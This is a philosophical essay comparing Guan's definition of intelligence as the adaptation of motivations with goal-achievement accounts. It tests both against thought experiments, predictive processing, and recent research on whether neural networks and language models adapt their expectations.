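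Heylighen thinks the acquired preferences are mostly decent. A language model learns facts and values from the same texts, so he says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest using human flesh as a raw material. That claim is too strong, since people have also written a great deal that is cruel, and Heylighen himself says that models need additional training to refuse harmful requests and that users can sometimes get around it. But his account does explain why a model's knowledge and preferences might be hard to separate in practice, even if they could be separate in principle.

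He and Wang are mostly answering different questions, so his view conflicts less than it seems to with Wang's claim that intelligence is value neutral. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that an intelligent system's original goals can have any content, but not that the system could do without preferences. Wang thinks any reasonably complex intelligent system needs something like feelings, because a quick sense of liking or disliking saves it from reconsidering all its reasons each time. He also agrees with Heylighen that such a system always has several goals competing for its attention.

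Having many values is different from being able to change them. Heylighen describes how a cracking twig can frighten an animal into fleeing from something it had been approaching. The animal already had both tendencies, and the noise only affected which of them it acted on, so this is not adaptation under Guan's definition. It would be adaptation if the animal stopped running away from the noise after finding each time that it was only a squirrel.

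## Do the motivational accounts handle the cases better?

An animal that stops fleeing from a harmless noise has adapted a motivation. On Guan's definition, this is a sign of intelligence even if the animal achieves nothing else. We can apply his definition and the goal-achievement definition to the same cases to see whether his works better.

Guan gives his own verdicts on Peter, the house owner and Mary. The table marks the other verdicts as inferred, because he discusses Adam and Chris only before introducing his definition and does not discuss the rest. The verdicts in the second column are all based on actual results.

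| Case | If intelligence is success | If intelligence is motivation adaptation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter measures the hypotenuse with a ruler | Unintelligent, if intelligence requires bounded optimality | Intelligent | Guan |
| House owner in a vegetative state | More intelligent than the entrepreneur | Unintelligent | Guan |
| Mary keeps the house she loves | More intelligent than the entrepreneur | Unintelligent decision by an intelligent person | Guan |
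| Lookup-table machine | Highly intelligent | Unintelligent | Inferred |
| Adam avoids the mushrooms by instinct | Intelligent | Depends on whether he could change his mind | Inferred |
| Chris avoids them by association | Intelligent | Intelligent, but slow to adapt | Inferred |
| Doctor who can't stop smoking | Unintelligent about smoking | Unintelligent about smoking | Inferred |
| Weather Watchers | Unintelligent | Unintelligent | Inferred |
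| Man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays | Can be intelligent | Can be intelligent | Inferred |

Motivation adaptation works best in cases of undeserved success. The house owner is unaware of everything, so he could not respond if the price of his house fell. The lookup-table machine can answer any remark, but its tapes stay the same whatever happens to it.

Guan thinks Peter shows intelligence when he finds a way to get the answer by drawing and again when he learns the theorem. When Peter then applies the theorem, Guan says, he is only acting on a motivation he already has, which is why using a powerful method by rote can seem unintelligent. But this conflicts with Guan's definition of an intelligent action, which requires only that the agent could adapt if the result were unexpected. Peter could adapt, since he would check his arithmetic if he got 50 cm for a triangle the size of a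 biscuit.

Mary's case is less clear than the table suggests. Guan calls her decision unintelligent because she would not adapt if the market changed. But she expects only to go on living in her house, and she could still do so if its price fell. If a surveyor told her the house was about to collapse, she might adapt sensibly. Guan is judging her by what an investor would expect. In his other version, Mary believes that the things she loves will increase in value, so she expects a profit. If one bad year would make her give up this belief, her decision was intelligent by his definition, although she made it for a silly reason.

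The definition also conflicts with Guan's intuition that neither Adam nor Chris acts intelligently. Chris expected a meal, vomited, and became less inclined to eat the mushrooms, so he changed a motivation because of an unexpected result. In the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model, a standard model of learning by association, an animal learns more when what happens differs more from what it expected. Guan can say that Chris adapts more slowly than Betty, but not that he doesn't adapt. Even Adam's action might be intelligent, if he would reconsider after seeing his friends eat the mushrooms and enjoy them.

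The doctor who smokes is as much a problem for Guan as for his opponents. She expects to refuse the next cigarette and then lights it, so she has a motivation she can't control. Suppose she tries everything she can think of and still smokes. If intelligence is the ability to bring such motivations under control, she is less intelligent than a colleague who quits smoking easily.

Guan's account has more trouble with the Weather Watchers. It requires an agent to be able to initiate actions, and the expectation in a motivation is about what the agent will do. A Weather Watcher who notices that rain follows a west wind has changed her expectations about the weather, not about her own actions. Directing her thoughts might count as an action, but the pattern may have occurred to her without her doing so. Wang can easily call her intelligent, because in his theory both beliefs and goals adapt.

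An account based on changing motivations does not handle the case of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, although it should. On Monday he expects to book agony for Tuesday, and he does, knowing that he will mind the pain when it comes. Nothing unexpected happens, so he has no reason to adapt. He might cancel on Tuesday morning, but making the booking impossible to cancel would increase both his control and his pain.

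### Expecting less

Changing what you expect is often easier than changing what you do. When the singer in Guan's story aimed for a C and produced a B, he first responded by expecting a B instead. This helped him learn both notes, but if he had stopped there, his singing would have matched his expectations and he still couldn't have sung a C. He would also hardly ever be wrong if he expected only to make a noise.

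In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss what he called adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what they can get. He thought it was a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Keeping the fox away from the grapes seems to do him no harm, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. The fox's wants change without his knowing why, which Elster contrasted with deliberately changing what you want, as a Stoic might.

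Guan's definition doesn't distinguish between the fox and the Stoic, since both bring what they expect into line with what they do. It may also apply to a simple machine. Suppose someone has mixed up the wires in a vending machine with ten buttons, so that only four deliver the snack on their label. After each sale, a sensor changes the button's label to match the snack that came out. Soon all ten labels are right. If a label counts as an expectation, the machine has gone from four controllable motivations to ten, although every button delivers the same snack as before. Guan could deny that a label is an expectation, but he would then have to explain what an expectation is.

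His partial answer is that higher-level motivations can limit which expectations an agent may change. The utilitarian shopkeeper could not simply get used to overcharging her customers, and a singer who wants to perform a particular song can't settle for the wrong note. But then the singer keeps trying because he has the goal of performing the song, and a singer without such a goal could still gain control by expecting less.

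Predictive processing, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce errors in the brain's predictions, has a similar problem. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, an agent that cared only about avoiding surprise would look for the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. Hunger would not drive it out, because an agent that expects to starve, and does, has made no prediction error. Sun and Firestone argue that hunger is highly predictable for someone sitting in a dark room, and they quote the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it".

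Defenders of the theory have several answers. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which reduces its errors over the long term will explore, because what it learns now prevents errors later. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say that we are drawn to situations where we reduce our errors faster than we expected, which a dark room can't offer. They add that we start out more confident of good outcomes than the evidence warrants, and that this confidence leads us to bring those outcomes about.

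The idea about the rate of improvement fits Guan's definition of intelligence as the ability to increase control, not as having it. Someone in a dark room may have perfect control but can't increase it. However, the vending machine also improved, from 40% to 100%. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report that critics of predictive processing think we need desires at some point to explain why anyone acts. Guan seems to need them too, to explain why the singer should care about singing a C.

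### Trivial skills and settled experts

Guan requires both the number and the proportion of controllable motivations to increase, but some motivations hardly matter. Suppose someone learns to tap the table once when she sees card 1, twice when she sees card 2, and so on up to card 100. She has gained 100 controllable motivations, while a year of violin lessons might add four. We could give more weight to difficult or useful skills, but we would have to choose the weights, as Legg and Hutter have to choose how much each environment counts.

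It is also hard to say what counts as one motivation. Peter's ability to apply the theorem to any right-angled triangle seems to be a single motivation, while someone who has memorised the answers for 500 triangles seems to have 500. Counting motivations would therefore give a higher score to the person who understands less.

A 70-year-old watchmaker may no longer need to adapt her methods. She has seen every fault, her repairs work as she expects, and she has worked the same way for twenty years. She is still intelligent by Guan's definition if she could work out what to do with an unfamiliar watch. But in discussing Peter and the theorem, Guan suggests that using a method you already have shows no intelligence. If so, hardly anything she does at work is intelligent.

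Suppose she also lost the ability to learn. Something like this happened to Henry Molaison, who had part of his brain removed in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events, though he could still improve at some physical skills. Two years after the operation he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. He could follow a conversation or work through a problem as long as he kept it in mind. To call Molaison as intelligent as he seemed, Guan has to count temporary adaptations as well as lasting ones.

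### Is control just another goal?

Guan offers his definition as an alternative to judging agents by their success, but control looks like a kind of success. Suppose an agent acts on *n* motivations, and *m* of them lead to the action it expected. We can write its performance as

P = *m* / *n*

In Guan's story, the singer's score rises from 0/1 to 2/2. Guan considers an agent intelligent if it can increase both *m* and *m*/*n*. If having your expectations met is a goal, he has defined intelligence as the ability to achieve that goal.

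One reply is that we can describe almost anything as pursuing some score. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Learning without training* about gradient descent, a standard way of training neural networks in which each step is meant to reduce a measure of error. They note that any series of changes fits this description if we can choose a new measure for every step. For example, a number *w* that goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4 reduces −2*w* in the first step and 3*w* in the second. But these measures only restate the changes. This reply doesn't help Guan, because *m*/*n* is the same measure at every step and he says that control is the value involved in intelligence.

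He could also say that control is very different from success at ordinary goals. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They trained a language model on a text-based game with household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. They rewarded one version for predicting what it would observe after each action, another for predicting observations from unrelated moments in the game, and a third at random.

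| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% |
| Rewards for true outcomes | 57.00% | 37.30% |
| Rewards for wrong outcomes | 27.25% | 34.55% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% |

The version trained on wrong outcomes was much worse at predicting than the version trained on true outcomes, but almost as good at the tasks. When the game didn't list the permitted actions, it completed more tasks, 14.5% against 9.0%. Having accurate expectations is therefore different from achieving other goals. Control could still be a goal, but it would be an unusual one.

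These results also count against Guan's suggestion that becoming better at adapting will make machines perform better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training models to predict their environment improved their results on seven tests of agents, but Che and colleagues show that such a gain need not come from better prediction.

Guan's best reply starts from his claim that an end must lie outside the agent. If an agent could adopt whatever end it wanted, he argues, there would be no point in measuring how well its actions served that end. Control doesn't lie outside the agent, because the singer can get it just by expecting a B. So control is not an end, and defining intelligence by control doesn't define it as achieving goals.

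But this reply relies on the same freedom that allows the singer to settle for less. If Guan limited that freedom, perhaps by saying that agents may lower their expectations only for a good reason, agents would have to meet a standard they couldn't simply adopt, and control would be an end after all. It is hard to see how Guan could answer both this objection and the one about sour grapes.

Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation is less vulnerable to the counterexamples. The farmer who planted early after ten warm springs adapted well even though a frost killed her crop. Scoring her by how well her experience supported the change would measure her use of evidence, and she could get the highest score without achieving anything. But Wang also describes intelligence as achieving goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, which is a goal-achievement definition.

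Dewey thought that people form ends in response to some trouble or lack, so we might judge a new end by whether it removes the trouble. The people who burned down houses to get roast pork do better once they can have both pork and houses. But what someone regards as a trouble can also change as she learns more, and then she has no fixed P to maximise. This makes Dewey's account the hardest to turn into a goal-achievement definition, and it makes it harder to say when a change of ends is an improvement, since the fox gets rid of his trouble by no longer wanting the grapes. Dewey could ask what the fox has learned. The fox is revising his end in light of what reaching it would involve if he gives up because he sees that the branch would break under him, but not if he merely stops wanting the grapes without having learned anything.

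### Do neural networks adapt their motivations?

Guan argues that the neural networks of his time could not adapt in his sense and so were not intelligent. He says that developers adjusted chatbots to produce answers like those in their training data, not to answer the question. He also argues that an ordinary network has an expectation only at its output, where training compares the result with the right answer. By contrast, someone drinking from a bottle expects to lift her hand, then to bring the water closer to her mouth. Guan thinks that a network without such a series of expectations can't learn what causes what.

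His point about chatbots is out of date. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Even training on ordinary text looks much like motivation adaptation. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual word. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, to reduce the error. This changes the process to match an expectation more closely. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, interviewed by Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), objects that such a model learns what a person would say, not what its own actions will cause. This is a fair objection to training on text, but it doesn't apply to the agents that Che and colleagues trained to predict the results of their actions.

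Guan's argument about expectations inside the network would also rule out too much. People adapt even if no single brain cell expects anything. If a motivation can be a group of brain cells, as he suggests, it could also be a group of artificial neurons.

In predictive coding networks, every layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring one and learns from its own errors. Deep versions of these networks have been hard to train, because information about the final error fades as it passes back through the layers. If a tenth of it survives each step, a layer ten steps away gets one ten-billionth. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) added direct connections from the output and trained networks of up to 128 layers to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) used a different method to match the performance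 of ordinary training at the same depth.

In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained a network on videos, with each level predicting its own future input, and compared its activity with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. The network's activity resembled the scans significantly more closely than that of two standard vision models in 7 of 14 comparisons, and never significantly less closely.

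These networks have the internal expectations that Guan asks for, but it is doubtful that they make the difference he thinks they do. Mohammadi and Ororbia point out that once the activity in a predictive-coding network settles, its error signals are the same as those in ordinary training. So two networks could learn the same things even if only one made predictions at every layer. Moreover, the layers predict one another's activity, whereas Guan's motivations involve expectations about what the agent will do.

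Most language models' weights stop changing after training, and Heylighen concludes that the models don't learn from prompts. Sutton similarly says that an unexpected reply from a user will not change the model. Patel answers that models do adapt within a conversation, for example when they abandon one approach to a mathematics problem and try another.

Dherin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the networks behind most language models, adding text to the prompt has the same effect as changing some of the weights. Suppose the network multiplies an incoming signal by a weight of 2. If extra text raises the signal from 3 to 4.5, the output is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the text, a weight of 3 would give the same output, since 3 × 3 = 9. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to more realistic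 networks. But the result holds for any text, even nonsense, and for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that the equivalent change in weights is a sensible response to anything.

The household game provides better evidence. Before the extra training, the model spent about 25% of its steps repeating the same actions and getting the same results. After training on true outcomes, that share fell to about 3%, although the model's weights were fixed while it played. It also more often proposed one action and then chose another. An agent that stops repeating an action that isn't working seems to be adapting in Guan's sense, at least for a while.

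Some newer designs also change part of the network during use. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) describes one called Titans, which updates its memory more when the text is more surprising. *Mela* (2026) describes this surprise as the gap between the input and what the model currently predicts. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) notes that the main weights of such models stay fixed while the memory changes. *TIMA* (2026) notes that most of these methods suit reading or answering single questions better than acting, and instead updates an agent's memory from the record of its observations, thoughts and actions. That approach is closer to the adaptation Guan has in mind.

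Guan could require the changes to last, but Molaison would then have lost much of his intelligence along with his memory. If temporary changes are enough, ordinary language models can adapt too. Guan would then have to explain why the lookup-table machine can't adapt, since its place on the tapes changes with every remark. The obvious difference is that a language model can respond to a conversation that nobody has stored in advance, but his definition doesn't include this.
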